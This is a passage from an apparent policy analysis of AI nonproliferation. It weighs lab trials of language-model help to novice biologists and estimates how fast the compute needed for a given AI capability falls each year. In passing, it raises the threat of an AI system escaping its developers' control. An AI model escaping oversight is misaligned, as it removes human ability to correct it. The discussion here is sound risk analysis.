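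The group with access to models still did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but is compatible with a moderate one, or with none. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

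*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations, casts doubt on the idea that hands-on skill is the real barrier and that better models will not remove it. It looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set before assembling them. The original study had counted 56 of the 60 people in the language-model group who requested materials as choosing correctly. But many of them had asked for several pieces, some of them wrong, and in their last attempt only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage was perhaps 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

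The other participants might have failed in the lab anyway, and those who chose correctly may have been more able. But many of the failures began with wrong advice on a problem that could be solved with only a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak write in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

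Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using language models and eight weeks to finish, whereas a determined group could take much longer. But a real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, which the researchers supplied. The trial supports only the conclusion that, in mid-2025, the best models did not turn many novices into competent virologists within two months. For that kind of user, the threshold probably lay above those models' capability, by an unknown margin. Newer models have since come closer to it.

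There may also be no single level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people, some experts in biosecurity or virology and the rest forecasters with good records. Before they knew the trial's results, the median respondent expected 27% of the group with language models to finish the core tasks. The median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% if a future trial found that language models raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. These are guesses about rare events, but the estimated risk rises with the success rate, so a coalition would have to decide how much risk to accept and set its capability limit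 accordingly.

It also cannot easily keep the line up to date. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. Tests a model can take by itself are faster, but *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of their tasks are no longer informative. An error in placing the line changes T only modestly, though, because T depends on the logarithm of the shortfall.

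### The hardest case for each view

The absolute view is hardest to apply when models have already passed a plausible threshold. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI introduced Beam, an open-weight model. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert. All 13 models in the comparison beat that mark, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If a coalition had set its threshold at expert performance on this test, all 13 would have exceeded it.

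Supporters of absolute thresholds can fairly reply that the line was in the wrong place, since the laboratory trial shows that high scores don't translate directly into practical help. But if the coalition raises the line every time a model crosses it without causing a disaster, the threshold is no longer absolute.

Reflection AI judged Beam by a relative standard. It rated the biological risk "Limited", which means that Beam does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or add materially to the threats from comparable open-weight models. That may well be true of Beam and of each model that follows, but small increases in risk can add up to a large one, and a developer who compares each release only with comparable models never assesses the total. A relative standard is safer if it compares attackers' tools with defences that already exist.

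Even that comparison fails when a single event can do irreversible harm. An outsider five years behind the coalition might train a system that escapes its control, or release a model that helps someone start a pandemic that existing defences cannot stop. The coalition's lead would then have been useful only if it had helped to prevent the event.

Toner and Barnett disagree more about how a delay should end than about the delay itself. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to hold back open releases by a year or two to give defenders time. Such a delay makes sense where defenders can finish their work. Governments know how to screen DNA orders and stockpile masks, so T can serve as a deadline for biological risks. For loss of control, nobody knows how long it will take to find a reliable way to keep AI under control, and the outsider may reach the dangerous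 capability first.

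## Estimates from past models of how fast training gets cheaper

A coalition can treat T as a deadline only if it has a reasonable estimate of g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Nobody can measure g directly, so researchers estimate it from the training compute, test scores and release dates of many models. They work out how much of the improvement extra compute can explain and attribute the rest to better methods and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure technological progress, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital cannot explain. Any mistake about compute or capability also ends up in the unexplained part, which is one reason the estimates differ so much.

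### Image recognition and early language models

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI compared programs that could label photographs as accurately as AlexNet, the breakthrough program of 2012. By 2019 developers needed 44 times less compute to train one, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year. The comparison needed very little statistics, but it covered only one task at one level of performance. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later fitted a statistical model to about a hundred vision programs. It estimated that the compute needed halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.4-fold to 8-fold. This estimate matches the halving time in the ImageNet example from Pilz and colleagues.

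For text, the standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It assumes that a model's loss (its error in predicting text) depends on its number of parameters N, the number of tokens D in its training data, and the year:

loss = E + A/(N·e^(pt))^α + B/(D·e^(qt))^β

Here t is the number of years since the start of the data, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model. The rates p and q are how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. After a year of progress, a developer can reach the same loss with N smaller by a factor of e^p and D smaller by a factor of e^q. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so it falls by a factor of e^(p+q), which is g. Fitting the equation to the data showed the compute requirement halving about every eight months,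 or falling roughly 3-fold a year. The 95% interval, recalculated later with more data, runs from 1.5 to 64.

The equation assumes that all developers in a given year are equally skilled. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this assumption can bias the estimates. If companies with better methods feel less need to gather enormous data sets, large data sets will tend to go with poor methods. The fit then underestimates how useful data are and attributes too much of the improvement to the passing of time. If the most skilled companies also have the most data, the fit understates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 93% when skill and data had a correlation of −0.5, and at 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5.

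There is some evidence that the estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, where the methods stay fixed, the exponent β is about 0.37, while the fit to past models gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so it could be about nine times too high. If that applied to the whole threefold yearly gain, g would be only about 1.13. An outsider with a thousandth of the compute it needs and a constant stock of chips would then wait more than fifty years instead of six.

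Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, because the experiments and the historical data could differ for many other reasons. The original study attributes the discrepancy to the size of the models in its data. Recent models match older ones with a small fraction of the compute, which is also hard to reconcile with a g of 1.13.

### Which kind of progress matters to a non-party

Aaron Scher, who wrote MIRI's estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year and is the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the least training compute needed to reach a capability some model already has. Frontier progress is the yearly gain in what the most advanced developers get from a given amount of compute. Anyone with data on released models can estimate catch-up progress, but estimating frontier progress involves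 asking what would have happened in other circumstances, such as how good a model OpenAI could have made in 2020 with the compute of 2025.

Unlike leaders, followers know that the capability is achievable, and they can often train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives DistilBERT as an early example. It kept 97% of the capability of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, and took about 3% of the compute to train. Leaders may still gain more from some improvements. If extra compute brings diminishing returns near the frontier, a modest improvement in methods there can replace a great deal of compute.

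The formula for T should use catch-up progress. A non-party needs only one model that is good enough, and that model is just as dangerous if the non-party made it by copying. For the same reason, researchers studying non-parties should keep distilled models in their data. Frontier progress is more useful for predicting how fast the leaders would advance if they kept going.

Past catch-up rates probably overstate g if the coalition halts before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because the outsider then has no stronger model to copy. Gan's model of catching up suggests this.

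### Many tests on one scale

Tests of AI models go out of date quickly. A test hard enough to separate this year's best models can't separate models from three years ago, which all score close to zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by giving every model a capability and every test a difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. They estimated these values together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 tests. On this scale, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

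The next step was to separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. They assumed that

capability = s·ln(F) + m

where F is training compute, s is how strongly capability responds to compute, and m is the quality of the methods and data. If m rises by Δm in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δm/s).

Estimating s required models that differed in compute but not in methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes, met this condition and gave an average s of 0.168. Among the leading models, m rose by 0.297 a year, so g was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

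The estimate of g then depends on s, which differs across the three generations. Llama 2 alone gives a g of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Ho and colleagues also estimated s from every model with known compute, which lowered g to 2.7, but this method mixes up the effect of compute with that of improvements in methods that arrived at the same time. A regression on compute and release date together raised g to 20. The figure of 6 is therefore a choice from a range of about 3 to 20, all from essentially the same data. Adding distilled models, which the main analysis left out, hardly changed the estimate.

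### A line through the cheapest models

Scher's method is more direct. It uses the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In 2025 the index was an average of ten tests. For a given level on the index, say 20 points, Scher lists the models that reach it in order of release, then keeps the first one and each later model that took less training compute than every model before it on the list. Scher then fits a straight line to the logarithm of these models' training compute against their release dates. The slope of the line is the rate of catch-up progress at that level.

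The first model in the data to reach 20 points was GPT-4, in March 2023. Seven later models, the last in July 2025, each reached that score with less training compute than any model before. A line through all eight models puts the fall in required compute at 8.6-fold a year, or about 150-fold over the period.

Repeating this at every five points gives very different slopes. At 25 points the compute requirement fell 210-fold a year, and at 45 points it fell 30,000-fold. At 50 points it fell only 2.1-fold, but that line includes only two models, released five weeks apart. Scher gave no weight to levels of 50 and above, and less weight to the lowest levels. The weighted average slope is 57-fold a year, which MIRI rounds to 60, and the median slope is 16-fold.

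The weighted average of 57 depends heavily on the line at 45 points. Without that level, it falls to about 25, while the median hardly changes, so the median is the better summary. Scher's own overall estimate is also lower than the headline figure, at about 20-fold a year with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix, using their own capability scale. Their slopes ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10, and they considered the method unreliable because so few models determine each line. Scher replied that their preferred method is no better, since it estimates s from only twelve Llama models. That reply is fair, but it is a reason to trust both methods less.

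A pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba makes a useful check. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and learned from 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, plus 10% for later training, it took

1.1 × 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, and training compute is proportional to the parameters in use. Scher estimated that its training took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an eleventh of the earlier model's, and it scored higher on the index. That is a fall of about 46-fold a year. The same elevenfold fall would have taken 7.1 months at 57-fold a year and more than ten months at 16-fold. This pair was chosen because both models were unusually efficient, so it cannot establish an average, but it shows that a rate far above 3-fold a year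 is possible for a company with good access to recent methods.

### Wasteful models and the starting point

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone*, objected that Scher's result came from two unusual models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. In his view, Meta and xAI had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any competent developer who matched these models later would appear to have made huge progress.

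Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that the original objection was mistaken, but still thought that removing two models changed the average a lot. Even without Grok 3, the slope of the line at 45 points is still more than 3,000-fold a year.

Comparing models released close together can give implausibly high rates. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute or less. It is implausible that methods improved tenfold in that week. Ho and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute about a month after Grok 4's release. Compounded over twelve months, that would be a more than 200-million-fold reduction in compute.

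Shah suggested keeping two figures, one for catching up with wasteful models and one for catching up with efficient ones, and this is right for planning an agreement. In the formula for T, the correction for the first developer's waste belongs in C0, the compute that a team with the best methods would need at signing. If a coalition based C0 on its own last model, and that model had used five times the compute it needed, the coalition would have to divide C0 by five once, but it should not expect another fivefold saving every year.

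Missing data may bias the estimate the other way. Companies such as OpenAI and Google rarely disclose training compute, so the analysis omits many of the best models. Shah would usually expect this to make progress look too slow, but it can also make progress look too fast. For example, OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, and including it would have made the line at 45 points start lower and slope more gently.

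### Training for tests, and compute that nobody counts

Developers can train models to score well on popular tests without improving them as much at other tasks. Test questions also end up in training data. Both problems get worse over time, which makes later models look more efficient than they are.

Ho and colleagues checked whether models look stronger on the tests that AI companies advertise, as they should if companies train for those tests. They compared nine tests on which companies had published their own scores with ten on which none had. Models did look stronger on the first group, by 0.12 points on the common scale, a difference small enough to have arisen by chance. But on the paper's own conversion from capability to compute, 0.12 points corresponds to about a doubling of compute, so the comparison cannot rule out an effect large enough to matter. If an extra factor of two had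 built up over two years of data, correcting for it would lower a g of 16 to 11 and a g of 6 to about 4.

A single score can also hide a cheap model's weaknesses. In April 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, which runs on a single H100, matched a version of GPT-5 on the Intelligence Index at 42 points. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) adds that the smaller model was well ahead on tasks that require a series of actions, but far behind on a test of recalling facts and not inventing them, where it scored −42 against GPT-5's −10. Small models can generally store fewer facts, so a dangerous capability that depends on obscure technical knowledge may get cheaper more slowly than the index suggests.

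Many newer models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more inference compute. Shah argued that training compute used to be a good stand-in for the total cost of a capability, but no longer is. Scher replied that the absolute cost of a dangerous task is usually small. In one study, language models wrote working attacks on software for about $24 each, so an attacker would care much more about whether the model could do the job at all. Shah thought cost still mattered for the harder tasks at the edge of what current models can do.

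For the two Qwen models, extra reasoning explains less than it seems to. The newer one probably performed fewer operations in total to complete the index, because it wrote about seven times as many tokens but uses only a twenty-fourth as many parameters per token. At market prices, though, it cost perhaps eleven times as much to run. The base versions of the two models, before any training in reasoning, were also very close in capability.

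Post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions, distorts the estimates in two directions. *Algorithmic progress in language models* measures models by how well they predict text, so it misses the benefits of post-training and understates progress. Scher's index captures those benefits, but its data generally omit the compute used for post-training, which overstates progress. Scher believes that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as the main stage for the vast majority of the models. Grok 4 was an exception, and there will be more if developers keep expanding post-training. The data also omit the compute used to train a larger model that later taught a smaller one. That omission is appropriate here if the larger model is public, because a non-party would not have to train it.

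### Two forecasts for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the index. Scher forecast that a year later, the least compute used to train a model that scores 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah forecast about 3 × 10^23, roughly a thirteenth, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Scher had thought Shah expected slower progress. Shah replied that true catch-up progress would be slower than this forecast implied, because test scores exaggerate it.

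The date has passed, but the answer is unclear. Artificial Analysis soon replaced three of the ten tests with harder ones, so 65 points no longer represents the same level of capability. There are many capable models. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* ranks the model 100th of 242 on Epoch AI's capability index, down from 10th of 142 when it entered. Reliable information is missing on how much compute it took to train the smallest of its successors.

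A rough estimate is still possible. Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp*, which republishes Artificial Analysis scores, lists the model at 32.9, apparently on the harder index. By April 2026, Qwen3.5 35B A3B had scored 37 using only 3 billion parameters per token, according to Artificial Analysis. If Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen2.5, training took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, very close to Shah's forecast. If training took as much compute as it did for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figure is 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The second assumption seems more likely, because that earlier model's compute implies it was already trained on around 40 trillion tokens.

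On the second assumption, the requirement had fallen about fivefold in about half the year. That is less than either man's central forecast but inside both intervals, and a cheaper model may well have qualified by the end of September. Later in April, Design for Online's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B* (2026) listed a successor with the same number of parameters in use at 43.5, so models of this size were still improving quickly. We can't tell from this outcome whether 5, 13 or 20 was the best forecast for the full year, but it is evidence against a g of 1.13, at which a fivefold fall would take thirteen years.

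### Prices for using a model

Prices offer a check that does not depend on estimates of training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models through entire tests between April 2024 and late 2025. They used whole tests because a newer model may have a lower price per token than an older one but use many more tokens. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and estimated that the price of a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

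Competition and cheaper hardware account for some of this fall in price. Looking only at open-weight models reduces the effect of competition, because any company can offer to run them and they therefore sell at close to cost. Dividing out the fall in hardware prices as well leaves an estimate of about 3-fold a year from better methods. This is an average, and the rate varies widely with the level of performance. On difficult science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year before these adjustments, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Scher also found steeper declines at higher levels of capability, which are the levels that mostly concern a coalition.

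Others have reported much faster declines, up to 1,000-fold a year, but they used prices per token. Their data also went back to the first months after ChatGPT's release, when prices may have been falling unusually fast.

It is uncertain how a fall in running costs translates into training costs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a rule that the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. If better methods made models three times smaller and the rule held, training compute would fall ninefold, which is close to the middle of the direct estimates. But Alibaba's two models are far from fitting the rule. The newer one uses 24 times fewer parameters per token, so training compute should have fallen 576-fold. It fell only elevenfold, because Alibaba trained the smaller model on much more text. Running costs can also fall because of better software for serving customers, which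 doesn't make training cheaper. Scher took the price data as a small reason to expect slower catch-up than 20-fold to 60-fold a year, and it is hard to conclude more from them.

### Choosing a value

Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 study of language models and *A Rosetta Stone*, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026 and made a best guess of 10-fold a year. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the number might change from one day to the next. But several approaches give at least a few-fold a year, as does a simple comparison between two OpenAI models. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 in 2020 and does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From this, Ho calculates an improvement of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

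The main recent studies take their figures for training compute from the same organisation, Epoch AI, so an error in its database would affect all of them. The agreement between their estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

The table shows how long an outsider would need under each estimate if it had a thousandth of the necessary compute and its stock of chips stayed constant.

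| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Interval | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 6.3 (1.7 to 17) |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%, across Llama families) | 3.9 (1.8 to 10) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | 3.0 (1.8 to 10) |
| MIRI, overall view | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) | 2.3 (1.3 to 10) |

The first row leaves out post-training, which partly explains why it is the lowest. Anthropic has informally estimated the gain from post-training at threefold a year, without giving reasons. If methods improved threefold a year at each stage, the combined gain would be ninefold, close to Ho's best guess. That makes 10 a more sensible central value than 3 for current models, though the evidence for the post-training figure is very weak.

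Ho has doubts about the 10-fold yearly gain because of the total it implies. At that rate, methods would have become a million times more efficient in the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from methods that help more as training runs get larger. If so, a non-party with small clusters and poor data might gain much less than 10-fold a year.

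Estimates from the second half of 2026 have not narrowed the range. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four earlier estimates and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. This is lower than Ho's figure mainly because Tadepalli wanted to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, and so relied most on the price data for open-weight models. Even for that purpose, the published estimates differed by a factor of ten, and this input was the largest source of uncertainty in the result.

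*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also uses a figure of 10-fold a year, but unlike Ho's, it is for the growth of "effective compute", which combines better methods with better chips and higher spending. Better methods contribute only about 3-fold a year to that figure.

All of these estimates describe years in which people did nearly all the research. AI systems now do a growing share of it, which could raise g. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) checked public records of attempts to train small models ever more efficiently, including a long-running effort to speed up training of nanoGPT, a small language model. Language models had contributed to some of the records, but METR saw no clear change in the pace as of August. It found this puzzling because such systems had done so well on individual optimisation problems. Companies may be making faster progress in private, but an outsider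 would benefit only once the methods had leaked, been published, or shown up in the answers of models it could copy.

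## Experiments on where the efficiency gains come from

Estimates from past models give a single value of g for all developers, whether they have a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. A non-party has few chips, so a coalition needs to know whether better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. This is hard to tell from statistics on released models, because methods, data and compute all improved together. An experiment can change one and hold the others fixed, but large training runs are expensive, so most of these experiments use tiny models.

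### Removing one improvement at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), from the same MIT group as "Meek Models", is the most detailed attempt to trace the gains. The researchers tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that the standard study of language models implies. They took a modern design with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how many times as much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. That ratio is the component's compute-equivalent gain.

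Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the model rescales its internal numbers to keep them in a steady range. A better optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into adjustments to the weights, gave a 1.67-fold gain. A newer way of encoding each word's position in the text gave a 1.44-fold gain, and several other changes gave gains of less than 1.2-fold.

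The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separately measured gains, including the one from replacing the type of network developers used before 2017, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement. Gundlach and colleagues found a 7.9-fold improvement when they compared the complete old and new models. They suggest that components work best with others of their own generation, so an old component reduces efficiency more in a modern model than it did in an old one. Forecasts that multiply published gains will therefore tend to be too high.

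Gundlach and colleagues did not test every kind of improvement. Adding rough figures from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters at a time brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than the gain to be explained.

### Two changes that save more at larger scale

A possible explanation is that some improvements save a larger fraction of compute as training runs grow. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained series of models of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how quickly their loss fell. Removing the improvements made since 2017 hardly changed this rate, so those improvements save about the same fraction of compute at any size. The fraction saved by the 2017 change of network did depend on size.

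The older network, called an LSTM, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. Its replacement, the Transformer, lets each token draw directly on every earlier token, so the model can look back at a name on the previous page without having kept it in a summary. The fitted curves, with C for training compute, were

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2·C^−0.093

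LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7·C^−0.067

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the Transformer's remaining avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's. The Transformer's efficiency advantage therefore roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one loss level and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a ratio of about 77.

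The other change concerns how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. In 2022 Google DeepMind researchers showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and the amount of text should grow together. With 10^22 FLOP, the older rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. The newer rule, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, gives 9 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens. By the paper's formula, switching to the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor that grows with scale, from about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP to 7 at 10^23.

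At a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold efficiency gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, a 3.7-fold gain to better division of the budget, and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two gains, which depend on the size of the budget, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold gain counts equally. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold over the same eleven years, or 1.3-fold a year. They conclude that better methods have helped large developers much more than small developers.

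### From 10^17 FLOP to 10^22

The largest of these runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the figure for 2023 depends on extending the curves by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic and points out that the way gains depend on scale might itself change with scale. Small errors in the slopes also have a large effect over that range. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still matched the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

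The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers well, and very little has been written about how to do this for LSTMs. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) show how much tuning can matter. They found that adjusting a single setting in a widely used training recipe made it up to twice as fast. That speedup was as large as many of the gains that inventors of new optimizers had reported over the recipe. Gundlach and colleagues did tune the learning rate separately for each type of network, but they acknowledge that a wider search could narrow the gap.

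Even if the curves are right, the developers who miss out on the gains from scale are students and hobbyists, who have far less compute than a state outside the agreement would. An outsider with 290 H100s could do about 10^24 FLOP of training in a hundred days, ten million times as much as the largest of these runs. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could complete a 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP run in under a month. An outsider with that cluster would already get nearly all of the benefit that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale.

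### Gains that shrink, and gains at a fixed size

Other experiments also show that scale matters, but not always in favour of large developers. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide methods into "compute-independent" ones, which help at every size, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large models. They tested several on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table gives the compute-equivalent gains, where a figure below 1 means that the method made training less compute-efficient.

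| Method | Their classification | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

(FlashAttention arranges the same calculations so that chips finish them sooner. The last two methods simplify the way a Transformer looks back at earlier text, which saves memory.)

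The compute-dependent methods harmed the smaller model and did almost no harm to the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But the supposedly compute-independent methods lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers stopped every run after 50,000 steps, well before the models had finished learning. Still, a gain measured on a tiny model may not hold in a large one.

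Optimizers give clearer evidence of this. Wen and colleagues compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW, the usual choice, after carefully tuning all of them. The best was 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient in models with 1.2 billion.

The largest gains may still favour large runs. Gundlach and colleagues counted a twofold gain at every scale for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token, but other research suggests that this gain also grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts that at a budget of 10^22 FLOP, which is within reach of many states, a well-designed mixture-of-experts model would need less than a seventh of an ordinary model's compute.

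It helps in planning an agreement to know how fast methods improve when neither the model nor the data grows. The competition to train the small nanoGPT model as fast as possible comes close to measuring this. Entrants use eight H100s to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on fixed data. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that methods improved about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. The earlier experiments imply nearly the same rate at 10^18 FLOP, a match Gundlach considers suspiciously close. But for 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the gain was 2.9-fold in the experiments and 6.8-fold in the competition. Some of the competition's winning tricks probably work only at its model size.

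The rate of 1.6-fold a year excludes gains from better data. Gundlach's rougher estimate, which includes them, is 2.2-fold a year. For a state outside the agreement with a constant chip stock and a thousandth of the compute it needs, the higher rate shortens the wait from almost fifteen years to less than nine.

### Better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be progress in data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's much older Llama 2, despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes this mainly to Alibaba training Qwen3 on more text, and on text much closer to the tasks that people test models on, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. AI companies also pay experts a great deal to write questions and worked answers. Millidge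 offers no detailed measurements but proposes getting them by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The oldest text was web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest was a much larger collection, drawn from the whole web and filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

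Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding the recipe's effect to the data's effect predicted test scores well. But the savings in compute do not multiply. Multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives 44, while the combined improvement they measured was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. A developer who already had the newest data would therefore have gained little from also adopting the newest recipe, at least at this size.

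The results also depend on the test. Training on text that resembles textbooks helps models answer multiple-choice questions, and training on a collection that includes patents and court opinions gave worse results than training on the Reddit pages. Patel and Han expect that quite different data would work best for tests of programming or problem-solving. The cost of training a model with a dangerous capability might therefore fall quickly only if somebody collects suitable data for that capability.

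A comparison of costs also suggests a large role for data. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2, and a recent program called nanochat matches it for $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost 6-fold, better learning methods 5-fold, software tuned to the chips 2.5-fold, and better data 8-fold. Byrnes has no experience of training language models and offers the split only as a plausibility check. Gundlach suspects that better data alone gave a gain of perhaps 2-fold to 4-fold over this period, and that the rest came from using data more sensibly. OpenAI probably ran the same text through GPT-2 many times, which wastes compute.

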